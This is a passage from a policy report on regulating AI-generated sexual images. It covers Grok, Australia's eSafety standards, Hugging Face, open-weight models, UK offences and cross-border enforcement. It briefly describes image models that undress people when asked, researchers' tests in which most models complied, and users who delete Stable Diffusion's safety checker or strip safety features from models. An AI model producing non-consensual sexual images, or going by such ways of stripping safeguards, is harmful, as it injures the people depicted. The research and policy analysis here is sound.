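This argument is partly right. The user picks the victim and writes the request, and a small group does much of the harm. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users for 56%. Suspending them quickly would have helped a great deal. But the other 669 users had made one image each, and X could identify them only after the image was public. xAI could have refused all the requests in advance, and since ordinary requests produced the images, it can hardly argue that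 the misuse was unforeseeable.

Concentrating on Grok could also let X off too lightly. Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform's problem with AI-generated sexual images goes well beyond its own chatbot. He quotes a post that began by asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. His organisation, AlgorithmWatch, was trying to study such material when X blocked its research.

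The free-speech objection is strongest against blocking. Cutting off X would silence millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and Ofcom cites the effect on freedom of expression as a reason it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely. The objection also has some force against broad filters, because a rule against every revealing picture of a real person would ban jokes and political satire along with abuse. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini was a joke, and one user had Grok put Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume.

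Free speech is a much weaker objection to stopping a chatbot from making nude images of a private individual without her consent. Her interest in not appearing naked in front of her colleagues is far stronger than a stranger's interest in having the picture, and he can still criticise her in any other way. The US government has backed X in court against an earlier EU fine, but that case concerns checkmarks, not Grok.

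Deciding which images to ban is difficult. The EU's new ban covers intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts, so it does not apply to the bunny costume. It probably also excludes many of the bikini pictures in the January estimates, even where the woman had objected. AI Forensics thinks such definitions are too narrow, and gives the example of an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

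## Do the rules reach open-weight models and the companies that supply models?

In the Grok case, regulators had one company to pursue. Other developers don't deal with the public directly, but sell model access to other businesses or publish open-weight models for anyone to download. Online safety law gives regulators little power over these developers, because most duties fall on the company that builds an app with the model or the site that hosts the model file. Regulators also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

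### Selling a model to other businesses

Australia's DIS Standard has an "enterprise DIS" category for services that organisations buy for their own activities. The notes to the definition give two examples: a website for ordering commercial supplies, and a service that provides pre-trained AI models for customers to build into their own products. The Standard puts both in Tier 3, the lowest tier.

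Under the eSafety Commissioner's Standard, a supplier in this category does not have to assess its risks before it starts selling, although the provider of a low-risk chatbot does. The supplier otherwise has the same few duties as any Tier 3 service. It does not have to test the model, use its contracts to ban child abuse material, or cut off a customer whose app is producing such material.

A developer can have heavier duties for one service than for another that uses the same model, because eSafety's *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024) tells companies to classify each service separately. Signs that two services are separate include different sign-up processes, different ways to access them and little integration between their functions.

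Suppose a developer runs an image chatbot that lets adults make explicit pictures, and also sells the underlying model to a design software company. The chatbot is a high impact service, so the developer must test the model for that service, adjust it after failures and check the training data for abuse images. It has none of these duties for the version it sells. If the developer fixes the chatbot by retraining the shared model, the software company benefits too, but if it only adds a filter around the model, the software company may still get the unfiltered version. A developer with no consumer product never has the heavier duties.

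### Publishing a model for anyone to download

The Standard deals with open-weight models mainly through the sites that share them. A "model distribution platform" is a site that makes machine learning models available and lets users upload their own. The best-known example is Hugging Face, which hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026. Such a platform must:

- require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk of people using their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material
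- reserve the right to remove a model, restrict access to it or close the uploader's account
- enforce these terms when it learns of a breach
- take appropriate action, such as limiting access to a model, when it learns that someone is using the model to generate such material
- let Australian users report both the models and the material they generate
- have systems that deter and disrupt misuse of the platform.

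If eSafety takes a platform to court for not enforcing its terms, the platform has to produce evidence of what it did and why that was appropriate.

Several of these duties depend on what the platform knows. If a user downloads a model and makes abuse images on their own computer, the platform cannot see them. The Standard does not treat images made and kept elsewhere as part of the platform's service, so the platform has no duty to look for them. It has to act on the model only if it learns of this use, perhaps from another user's report. But some models are easy to spot without seeing any private images, because their uploaders give them explicit names and post sample outputs.

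Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small web apps that run a model in the browser. A separate website that did the same could be a high impact service, with a duty to test its models. But the Standard expressly excludes model distribution platforms from that category, even if their users can generate high impact material on the site. The platform has only its general duty to deter and disrupt misuse. The Space's creator might count as a provider, but could be an anonymous hobbyist overseas.

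A developer that publishes a model only on its own website is not a model distribution platform, because nobody else can upload there. eSafety's guidance places upstream developers in Tier 3, although a free public download doesn't fit neatly into a category about business customers. If the developer had to assess the website's risk, it could still argue for Tier 3, since people would make the images elsewhere.

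| How the public gets the model | Who has the main duties | Must anyone test the model? | Must anyone act on known misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own high impact chatbot | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| Another company's high impact app | App company | Yes, as far as the app company can | Yes, the app company |
| File on a model-sharing platform | Platform | No | Yes, the platform |
| File on the developer's own website | Developer, probably in Tier 3 | No | Probably not |

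### What eSafety obtained from Hugging Face

In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face from Civitai, a rival site. Civitai had banned the models under pressure from payment processors. Many were small add-on files that adapt an existing image generator to produce images of one particular person.

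Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found at least one model for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. All the material it reviewed broke Hugging Face's rules, which ban sexual content made without consent. Hugging Face removed some of the models after Transformer sent it a list, but it left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

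eSafety had its own concerns. Australians had downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to make child abuse material, including images of real children and of people who had survived abuse. In November 2025, eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns about compliance. All account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk of people using their models to make child exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face fails to act on a breach, eSafety can seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

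This was a modest result. The Standard had required such terms since December 2024, so Hugging Face was about 11 months late, and eSafety did not announce the removal of any models. Since December 2025, eSafety has been able to demand a yearly report on how many models the platform has found in breach and what it did about them. eSafety does not generally intend to publish these reports, so the public may never see the figures.

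Outside evidence suggests the new terms have not solved the problem. For the AI Forensics report *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the most-liked Spaces in June 2026. Among those that produced images or video, only 3% had code to check the output, and none had code to check users' prompts or uploaded pictures. The researchers then asked nine models behind popular image-editing Spaces to edit an AI-generated image of a clothed woman to make her topless, and seven did so at the first request.

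The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7%, or roughly 50, concerned a child. These figures are approximate because an AI model classified the requests and the researchers checked only part of its work. They also come from only a few Spaces and may not be typical of the whole site.

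Most of this activity falls outside the terms eSafety obtained, because they don't cover sexual images of adults. But the Standard requires a platform to enforce its own community standards when it learns of a breach. Read literally, this requirement could let eSafety act if Hugging Face ignored its own ban on non-consensual sexual content. A court might disagree, since the Standard's stated purpose is to deal with class 1A and 1B material.

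Hugging Face still removes some models after complaints. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that the company had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safety features, and many were still there. Australia's rules for platforms do not cover cyberattacks, but much as with the deepfake models, the company deals with the model someone has pointed out and leaves similar ones in place.

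### Why Civitai left the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to user-to-user services with links to the UK, wherever they are based. According to Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025), such links include having a significant number of UK users. The Act can therefore cover a site where people share models and the pictures they make with them.

Civitai blocked visitors from the UK at the end of 24 July 2025. A forum thread, *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, reproduces its notice to them. Civitai said it could not feasibly comply with the Online Safety Act, which it said required biometric age checks and complex risk assessments and made staff personally liable. The claim about biometric checks is overstated, because the Act requires effective age checks for some material but they need not be biometric.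 Still, a small site with millions of user uploads would find the risk assessments expensive.

Hugging Face responded very differently to Australian law, but Australia had asked for much less. Changing a contract takes little staff time or money compared with checking users' ages and assessing the risk of every kind of illegal content. A stricter law may therefore drive a site away instead of making it safer. The block also cut British users off from a great deal of lawful material, and they could still find many of the worst models on Hugging Face.

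In an October update on its investigations, Ofcom (2025) said that sites that had restricted British users' access would stay on its watchlist.

### Once people have their own copies

If Hugging Face removes a model that 20,000 people have already downloaded, their copies still work. They run without an internet connection, and neither the developer nor the platform can see the prompts, install a better filter or switch the model off. Anyone with a copy can also upload it to another site, as happened with the models that Civitai banned.

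Filters that work well on a hosted service are easy to remove from a downloaded model. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, comes with a checker that inspects each finished picture and returns an error if it is sexually explicit. A user who runs the software at home can delete that step.

The regulator can still act against people who use a copy of an open-weight model to build a public app, or who post abusive images they make with it. It cannot stop people from making such images in private and keeping them, which is a matter for the police.

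Running an image model at home takes suitable hardware and some technical skill. Bouchaud and Semenzin point out that most people use services that run the model for them. Pressure on Spaces, app stores and search engines can therefore still deter casual users, but not a determined offender who already has the files.

Payment companies can also apply pressure. Their demands led Civitai to ban models that depict real people, and eSafety has not persuaded Hugging Face to do the same. But payment companies are not accountable to any parliament, and they may also cut off lawful sexual content that they consider bad for business.

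### Should developers have duties before release?

If nobody can repair a model after people download it, the obvious time to act is before the developer publishes it. eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant has called for safety by design "through every stage of the AI life cycle", according to Cyber Daily. Once a developer has published the weights, however, users can remove any controls on prompts and outputs, because only the choices made in training are built into the model.

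A developer could remove abuse images from the training data, and perhaps all explicit images. Removing abuse images alone may not be enough, because a model that has learned what children and naked adults look like may be able to combine the two. Removing all nudity would make the model safer but less useful for medicine or art.

Neither step is permanent, because a model can be trained further. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train ordinary models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child. Filtering the original data would still leave offenders with more work to do and stop casual users from getting such images with a simple request.

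The EU's new ban on nudify tools comes closest to imposing a duty before release. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it covers AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images and those that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. A Space that undresses anyone on request looks like a clear target. It is less certain that the ban covers a bare model file, because the AI Act treats a model as only a component of an AI system.

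There are serious objections to giving open-source developers more duties. These developers cannot see who uses their models, so they could never meet a duty to prevent all misuse, and their only safe course would be to publish nothing. That would favour large companies that keep their models private. It would also hurt researchers, small businesses and people who run a model at home to keep their data private. Companies and industry groups raised similar objections to the draft Australian Standard. Hugging Face executives have condemned deepfake pornography, but wrote in an article quoted by Transformer that "responsibility lies with society as a whole".

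These arguments are strong against making a developer answerable for every image strangers make with its model, but much weaker against requiring it to remove known abuse images from its training data and test the model once before publishing it. The developer controls both steps, and neither takes more work as downloads increase. A fair rule could also require more of a company that releases a powerful image model than of a student who uploads a small experiment, but Australia has no such rule yet.

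### Criminal offences and lawful testing

The UK has created a crime aimed at the models themselves. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, a file or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Similar sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

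The offence covers models that people already trade. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Under the old law, someone who had such a model but had not yet made any pictures with it committed no crime.

The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets people who optimise models for this purpose. A company that publishes a general image model is therefore not liable, even if it knows some users will misuse it. A hosting site is also exempt if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly after finding out. Otherwise the site could be guilty, along with any manager who agreed to keep the file available. This gives hosts a stronger reason to act than a change in their terms of use, but it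 again depends on someone telling them about the file.

It isn't clear whether the offence has taken effect. The official text still marked it as not yet in force in August 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force*, a law firm's guide for police, lists offences on "image generators" among the changes now in force. This may refer to the Act's separate offence of making or supplying nudification tools, which Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* describes.

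The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to test whether a model can make child abuse images. Without authorisation, even responsible developers face a legal problem, because a successful test produces an illegal image. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The defence for authorised testers can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

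Authorised testing would be particularly useful for open-weight models, because the developer has only one chance to find a fault before the files spread. But the scheme permits testing without requiring it, and does not stop a developer from publishing a general-purpose model that fails.

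## Can a regulator make an AI company in another country obey?

A regulator can usually get a foreign company to comply if the company wants to keep its customers in the regulator's country. But a provider with no staff or assets there can ignore a fine, and the regulator may never collect it. This problem comes up often, because OpenAI and xAI are American and eSafety's nudify cases involved providers in the UK and Argentina.

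People often treat three questions as one: whether the law is written to cover the company, whether a court will confirm that it does, and whether anyone can enforce the order. The online safety laws are all worded broadly enough to cover foreign companies, and courts in the regulators' own countries have mostly agreed that they do. Regulators have had much more trouble enforcing orders abroad.

### When the laws claim to apply

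Australia has the simplest test. The eSafety Commissioner's DIS Standard applies to a service "wherever it is provided from", though "only so far as it is provided to end-users in Australia". It therefore covers a Californian chatbot when used by someone in Sydney but not in Los Angeles. The standard sets no minimum number of users.

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to a foreign service that has a significant number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market. The Act doesn't define a "significant" number. It can also apply to a smaller user-to-user or search service if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to think its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

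The EU's Digital Services Act covers a company only if it has a "substantial connection" with the EU. A company has one if it is established there, has many users there relative to the population, or aims its service at one or more member states. Prices in euros or advertisements in French would suggest that a company is seeking customers there, but having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough. China's 2023 rules cover services offered to the public on the mainland.

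These tests bring in many companies. The British government once estimated that the Online Safety Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, 25,000 of them in the UK, according to *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026). That leaves about 75,000 abroad. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that online safety had added 450 people to its staff (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). There are more than 160 foreign providers for each of those 450 people, so Ofcom can pursue only a few of the providers.

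### How large the fines could be

The maximum penalties look very different for a large developer and a tiny app maker. Suppose the developer has worldwide revenue of £15 billion a year and the app maker has £250,000. The table assumes that all this revenue counts, and uses a rough exchange rate of two Australian dollars to the pound.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Large developer | Tiny app maker |
|---|---|---|---|
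| Australia's codes and standards | 30,000 penalty units × A$330 × 5 = A$49.5 million per contravention | About £25 million | About £25 million |
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | £1.5 billion | £18 million |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | £900 million | £15,000 |

For the large developer, the Australian maximum penalty is about 14 hours' revenue. Even if a court found ten contraventions, the total would be less than a week's revenue. The British and European maximums are large enough to hurt even this developer. For the app maker, the Australian and British maximums are far more than it could pay, while the European one might be less than a lawyer's fees.

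Actual fines have been much smaller than the British maximum. Tech Policy Press' *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Ofcom fined the pornography providers 8579 LLC and Kick Online Entertainment £1.4 million and £830,000 respectively. The limit for the largest companies is in dispute. Meta has told a court that Ofcom wrongly gave itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude", according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. If Meta wins, the percentage in the British law may apply to a smaller revenue figure.

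### What the courts decided about X

The main Australian ruling on worldwide orders came after a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney in April 2024. eSafety ordered X to remove 65 posts containing the footage. X blocked them in Australia, but Australians could still see them with a VPN, so eSafety asked the Federal Court to make X hide them worldwide. The court granted a temporary order, but in May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it.

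The Online Safety Act required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the posts, which meant making them inaccessible to users in Australia. Kennett did not accept that reasonable steps included a worldwide ban. Such a ban would control what people in other countries could see on an American company's service, and he would not read the Act as interfering with other countries' authority in that way. He also thought an American court was very unlikely to enforce a ban. eSafety dropped the case in June 2024.

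Kennett was deciding only whether to continue a temporary order, so a later court could disagree. But his reasoning matters for AI because a company often serves the same model everywhere. If eSafety demanded that a company retrain a model, the change would affect answers in Canada and Japan too. A court that followed Kennett would probably let the company filter the answers Australians receive instead. The company might still prefer to retrain the model, since that could be cheaper than maintaining a filter for one country.

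X lost its other Australian case. In February 2023, eSafety sent Twitter Inc. a transparency notice about child sexual exploitation. Twitter merged into X Corp the next month. eSafety found the answers inadequate and issued a A$610,500 infringement notice. X argued that the duty to answer belonged to Twitter, which no longer existed. In October 2024, the Federal Court held that X had taken over Twitter's obligations under the law of Nevada, where the merger took place. The Full Court dismissed X's appeal in July 2025. A company therefore can't escape an Australian notice by merging, which matters for AI developers because they often restructure. The ruling did not set a final penalty, which eSafety was seeking in a separate case.

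British courts have also supported their regulator. In February 2026, Ofcom demanded detailed figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had encountered harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). All three do a lot of business in Britain, so they have good reason to comply.

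### Why Ofcom cannot collect from 4chan

Ofcom applies the UK's Online Safety Act to 4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously, but 4chan says it has no presence, infrastructure or operations outside the United States.

In 2025, Ofcom asked 4chan for its illegal content risk assessment and its worldwide revenue, but 4chan did not answer. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 that October, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. It also reports that Ofcom added £520,000 in March 2026: £450,000 for failing to check ages, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over the terms of service. When Ofcom demanded the £520,000 again, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

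By then 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had sued Ofcom in Washington. Their constitutional arguments relied on the rights to free speech, to protection from unreasonable searches and not to incriminate themselves, according to Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025). Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Ask Federal US Court to Declare Unenforceability* (2025) reports that they also argued Ofcom had not properly served its demands under a legal assistance treaty between the US and the UK.

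Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 without deciding the constitutional arguments. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits. There is an exception for commercial activity, but Contreras found that Ofcom was acting as a regulator, not as a business. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts to attack Ofcom rather than to defend themselves against it.

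This was a victory for Ofcom, but the judge also explained how 4chan could use the shield. To collect its fines, Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) quotes the judge as saying that such courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. Contreras added that American courts don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties even if the Constitution allows it.

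These remarks are not binding, because the ruling did not depend on them. Byrne calls 4chan's constitutional arguments correct, but the judge did not. The largest fine, for failing to check ages, may be the hardest to call unconstitutional, since in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. The rule against enforcing foreign penalties is probably the bigger obstacle for Ofcom. English and Australian courts traditionally follow it too.

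In October, Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts prevented the regulator from collecting fines, there would come a point where "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a news report of her evidence. Companies had paid only two of the 11 fines Ofcom had imposed under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites had blocked British users, and three were still operating unchanged.

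An American who runs a small nudify app from home could make the same calculation as 4chan. An American court would have less sympathy for the app, because US law makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent, but Ofcom would still be asking the judge to enforce a British penalty.

### Resistance from the US government

Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators that target their speech. Tsai quotes Byrne as saying that either bill would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom. If one passed, a company in 4chan's position could bring the same case again and have a judge consider its constitutional arguments. In February, Byrne (2026) counted bills in three states that would shield companies from foreign orders. He campaigns for such laws, so his claims about their prospects deserve some caution.

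Congress has also put pressure on regulators directly. In November 2025, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee asked eSafety's Julie Inman Grant to testify. In February 2026, the committee held a hearing on what it called Europe's threat to American speech. In *Can't Run; Can't Hide*, written for the campaign group Alliance Defending Freedom International, Price (2026) told the committee that European speech rules were reaching into the United States. *Why Ireland is at the Center of the Transatlantic Battle* (Carolan, 2026) reports that the committee accused Ireland's media regulator of "harassing" American platforms the same month.

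The US executive branch has used trade threats and visa bans to oppose foreign digital rules. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on US chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made.

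Companies that obey a foreign regulator can also face pressure at home. In August 2025, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy a foreign government might break US law.

This pressure has not stopped regulators from acting. The Commission fined X, opened the Grok case and designated ChatGPT after the threats began, and the UK decided to extend its Act to more chatbots. The pressure may have made regulators more cautious in ways that outsiders cannot see, so its full effect is hard to judge.

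### Is it overreach?

The American objection has some merit. People can open a website from almost anywhere, so a small company could come under dozens of countries' laws without seeking customers in any of them. It would then have to follow all those laws or pay to block users in those countries. The Blaze's opinion piece *The UK wants to enforce its censorship laws in the US* argues that an emailed demand from a European regulator has no legal force in the United States. A country also gives up an important power if it lets foreign officials decide what its citizens may publish at home.

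Regulators reply that they are protecting their own residents, not governing Americans. Ofcom says that the Online Safety Act can cover services based abroad, but that the duties concern people in the UK. 4chan could let Americans post whatever US law allows and still check the ages of British visitors. Similarly, a foreign carmaker has to meet British safety rules for the cars it sells in Britain, and few people would call that an attack on its home country.

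The regulators' argument is strongest where a company sells subscriptions to local customers, as the large AI companies do. It is weaker for a hobbyist who posts a free model on an American website and has never sought users in Australia. The free-speech argument is less settled for chatbots than for forums. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. Other courts may disagree, and users have their own right to receive information, so AI companies could still succeed with this argument.

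### What can a regulator do instead of collecting a fine?

Blocking a service works even if its owner never replies. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers or app stores to cut off access to a site. Another kind of order makes payment firms, advertising networks or search engines stop supporting it. These companies have offices and assets in the UK, so they can't ignore a British court. A nudify app that sells credits would suffer more from losing its payment provider than 4chan would from an unpaid fine.

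The court process is slow. In his letter to the House of Lords committee, Griffiths of Ofcom says that even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Ofcom also can't get an order just because a company hasn't paid its fine. If a site breaks the rules for a year and then blocks British users, it can keep the money. Griffiths suggests letting courts block a service for non-payment, and letting Ofcom order urgent temporary changes. He rightly says the second would need safeguards, because it is a considerable power to use without a judge's approval.

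Other regulators have narrower powers to block services. eSafety's older blocking power covers material showing extreme violence, although Australia has now added powers aimed at nudify tools. In the EU, a court can temporarily restrict access to a service, but only as a last resort against a serious breach that involves a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok much faster than any of these procedures normally allow. VPNs can defeat all these blocks, and Byrne says the State Department has been launching tools to help people get round them.

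The EU also requires foreign providers with no office there to appoint a legal representative, whom authorities can contact and hold liable for breaches. The British and Australian online safety laws have no general requirement of this kind. But a company that intends to ignore the law can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative, and even a local office doesn't guarantee cooperation. Carolan reports that Ireland's regulator, which supervises many American companies with European headquarters in Dublin, was fighting 12 lawsuits from technology companies.

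eSafety, Ofcom and several other regulators compare methods and coordinate their work through the Global Online Safety Regulators Network. This could help when a provider is based in a member's country. For example, if eSafety identified a nudify company based in the UK, Ofcom could use its domestic powers against it. But the network can't collect a member's fines, and no American agency has a general online safety law to enforce. The nearest equivalents are consumer protection cases, such as those the FTC and state attorneys general can bring.

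A large company would probably lose more by giving up its customers in a country than from any of these measures. If Australia provided 2% of the imaginary developer's £15 billion revenue, leaving the country would cost it £300 million a year, about 12 times the maximum penalty for one contravention. The developer would have good reason to obey even if eSafety could never collect a fine. But if a rule required a change that cost more than £300 million a year, the company might leave.

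X's conduct fits this pattern. It has fought regulators in several courts, and its owner calls their demands censorship, yet in October 2026 it sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles complaints about suspected hate and terrorist content. Byrne, who has no reason to understate the resistance, says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He may not know what the others did, but his figures suggest that most companies comply or at least avoid open defiance.

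Fines can also change a company's behaviour before it pays. When Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September 2026, it also announced that the provider had introduced age checks. Cheshire told MPs that the aim was to change behaviour and "not just fines or keeping score". Ofcom has an interest in making this argument because nine of its fines are unpaid, but the argument is sensible, since the number of companies that have fixed the problem is a better measure of success than the amount collected.

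### When does geo-blocking count as success?

Geo-blocking, or refusing users who appear to be in a particular country, usually satisfies the law. If a nudify app really has no Australian users, the DIS Standard no longer applies to it. Chub AI, several nudify services and Civitai all chose to geo-block Australia or the UK.

Fines and the threat of a court-ordered block may not be enough to keep British users off a site, as the case of a suicide forum shows. The forum was the first service Ofcom investigated under the Online Safety Act, and campaigners link it to more than 130 deaths in the UK. Ofcom fined it £950,000 in May 2026 and prepared to seek a court order to block it. The forum then blocked most British users itself. In July, Ofcom said it had no legal options left, although people could still get in with a VPN (Michael Bennett, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*,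 2026). Andy Burrows, who runs the suicide prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation, said the decision would "result in more lost lives".

As with nudify tools, a block mainly deters casual users. Someone in a suicidal crisis who already knows the forum may well make the effort to get round it, and so could a lonely teenager who has spent months talking to one AI companion. When such users are at risk, a regulator should be slower to close the case after a block.

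A British block does not protect British women from people who use a nudify app in other countries. The national blocks of Grok had the same limit. Only a change to the tool, or action by a regulator where the user or the provider is based, would protect women from those users.

The public loses very little when a nudify app leaves a country, but when a general site like Civitai leaves, lawful users lose access to it. A regulator that counts every departure as a success could drive out small companies while the largest ones stay.

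Before closing a case, a regulator could check whether the block covers mobile connections and mirror sites, whether the provider is advertising ways around it, and how much local traffic remains. Ofcom wants advance court orders against sites that have blocked British users. These orders would not stop people using VPNs either, but they would prevent a site's owner from reopening it to British users without VPNs whenever it liked.

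## Would a general duty of care work better than codes?

On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a law that will replace eSafety's codes and standards with a "digital duty of care", a general legal duty on online services to protect people from foreseeable harm. The duty takes effect in about a year. It can cover harms the codes miss, such as a chatbot that makes a child dependent on it. But it is less specific about what companies have to do, and eSafety may find breaches harder to prove.

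### Why Australia decided to replace its codes

eSafety made its generative AI standard in June 2024, and the government proposed repealing it in September 2026. The reasons come mainly from an independent review of the Online Safety Act, summarised in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The review found that the codes and standards had protected people but could no longer cope with the scale and complexity of online harm. It also wanted to move away from a "burdensome and complicated" way of making rules. The history of the AI rules supports that criticism: the industry began drafting codes in 2022, and those covering AI companions took effect only in March 2026.

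A code also covers only the problems its drafters thought of. Under a duty of care, companies have to look for risks themselves, including risks from new technology. The review suggested this could counteract their commercial incentive to keep people online as long as possible.

These criticisms are of the whole system and don't show that the AI standard had failed. The standard had been in force for less than two years when the government proposed repealing it.

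### From draft to law

The Australian Government published a draft bill on 8 September and gave the public two weeks to comment. Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that the lower house passed the bill in October with 23 amendments. The opposition Coalition was against it, so the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. In return, the Greens obtained higher penalties, an external complaints body and a right for individuals and groups to sue companies that breach the duty.

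The central test in Australia's digital duty of care changed twice between the consultation paper and the final law. *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), the Australian Government's May consultation paper, proposed requiring companies to take "reasonable steps" to maintain effective safety systems. The government's September draft required them to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". The final law requires them to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

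Under the September draft's version of the test, a company had to weigh how likely and how serious a harm was, what it knew or should have known, and which remedies were available. It could also consider the cost of those remedies and their effect on users' privacy. The Senate committee's report on the later bill has sections on cost and privacy as matters to take into account, so "appropriate action" probably involves a similar balance.

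### What companies will have to do

The May paper proposed covering every type of service already under the Online Safety Act, from social networks and chatbots to app stores and device makers. The final law leaves out low-risk services. Communications Minister Anika Wells gave the website of a café or a bookkeeper as an example.

The draft required companies to protect everyone from "seriously harmful" material and conduct, such as child sexual abuse, terrorism and encouragement of suicide. It also required them to protect children from pornography, bullying and content that encourages eating disorders, among other things. Its list of seriously harmful material and conduct didn't specifically mention fake nudes of adults. The woman in the earlier example, whose colleague used a nudify app on her photograph, might therefore depend mainly on eSafety's new powers against such apps.

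The draft required each company to assess its risks in writing at least once a year, and before any change that could create new ones. The company had to record what it was doing about each risk, how well it expected the measures to work and why. eSafety could demand the assessment within 30 days. It could also set "standards, benchmarks or other metrics" for the assessments. This would let it fix a weakness of the current AI standard, which is that nobody has said how to measure an "immaterial" risk.

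The new system also replaces the Basic Online Safety Expectations, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). Transparency notices are currently based on these Expectations, but eSafety would be able to require transparency reports under the new duty. The draft set a maximum penalty of 6,000 penalty units for failing to provide a report, 12 times the current maximum for ignoring a notice.

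The draft set a maximum of 60,000 penalty units for breaching the duty itself. A unit is now worth A$364, according to *Australia's digital duty of care reforms* by the law firm Lander & Rogers. The maximum is usually five times higher for corporations, which makes it A$109 million, twice the maximum for breaching a code. The Greens' deal raised the limit to 5% of global revenue. That would be £750 million for the imaginary developer with revenue of £15 billion, compared with about £27 million under the codes. Wells noted that 5% lies between Canada's 3% and the EU's 6%.

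### What changes for chatbots and model suppliers

Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that the law covers AI chatbot providers. But the draft seems to have been written mostly with social media in mind. Its list of risky design features was recommendation systems, endless feeds, counts of likes and views, disappearing posts, and versions of these features that work only for users with accounts. A companion app can keep a teenager talking without any of these, by flattering him or saying it misses him. The list was not exhaustive, though, and the minister could add to it.

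The duty could be stricter than the current standard for companies that supply models to other businesses, which the standard automatically places in its lowest tier. In its May paper, the Australian Government said that obligations would depend on a service's risk and on its opportunity to reduce that risk within the supply chain. A developer that sells access to a model usually knows more about its training than the app companies that buy access, and it can retrain the model. If the law covers the developer's service, it would be hard to argue that the developer need do nothing.

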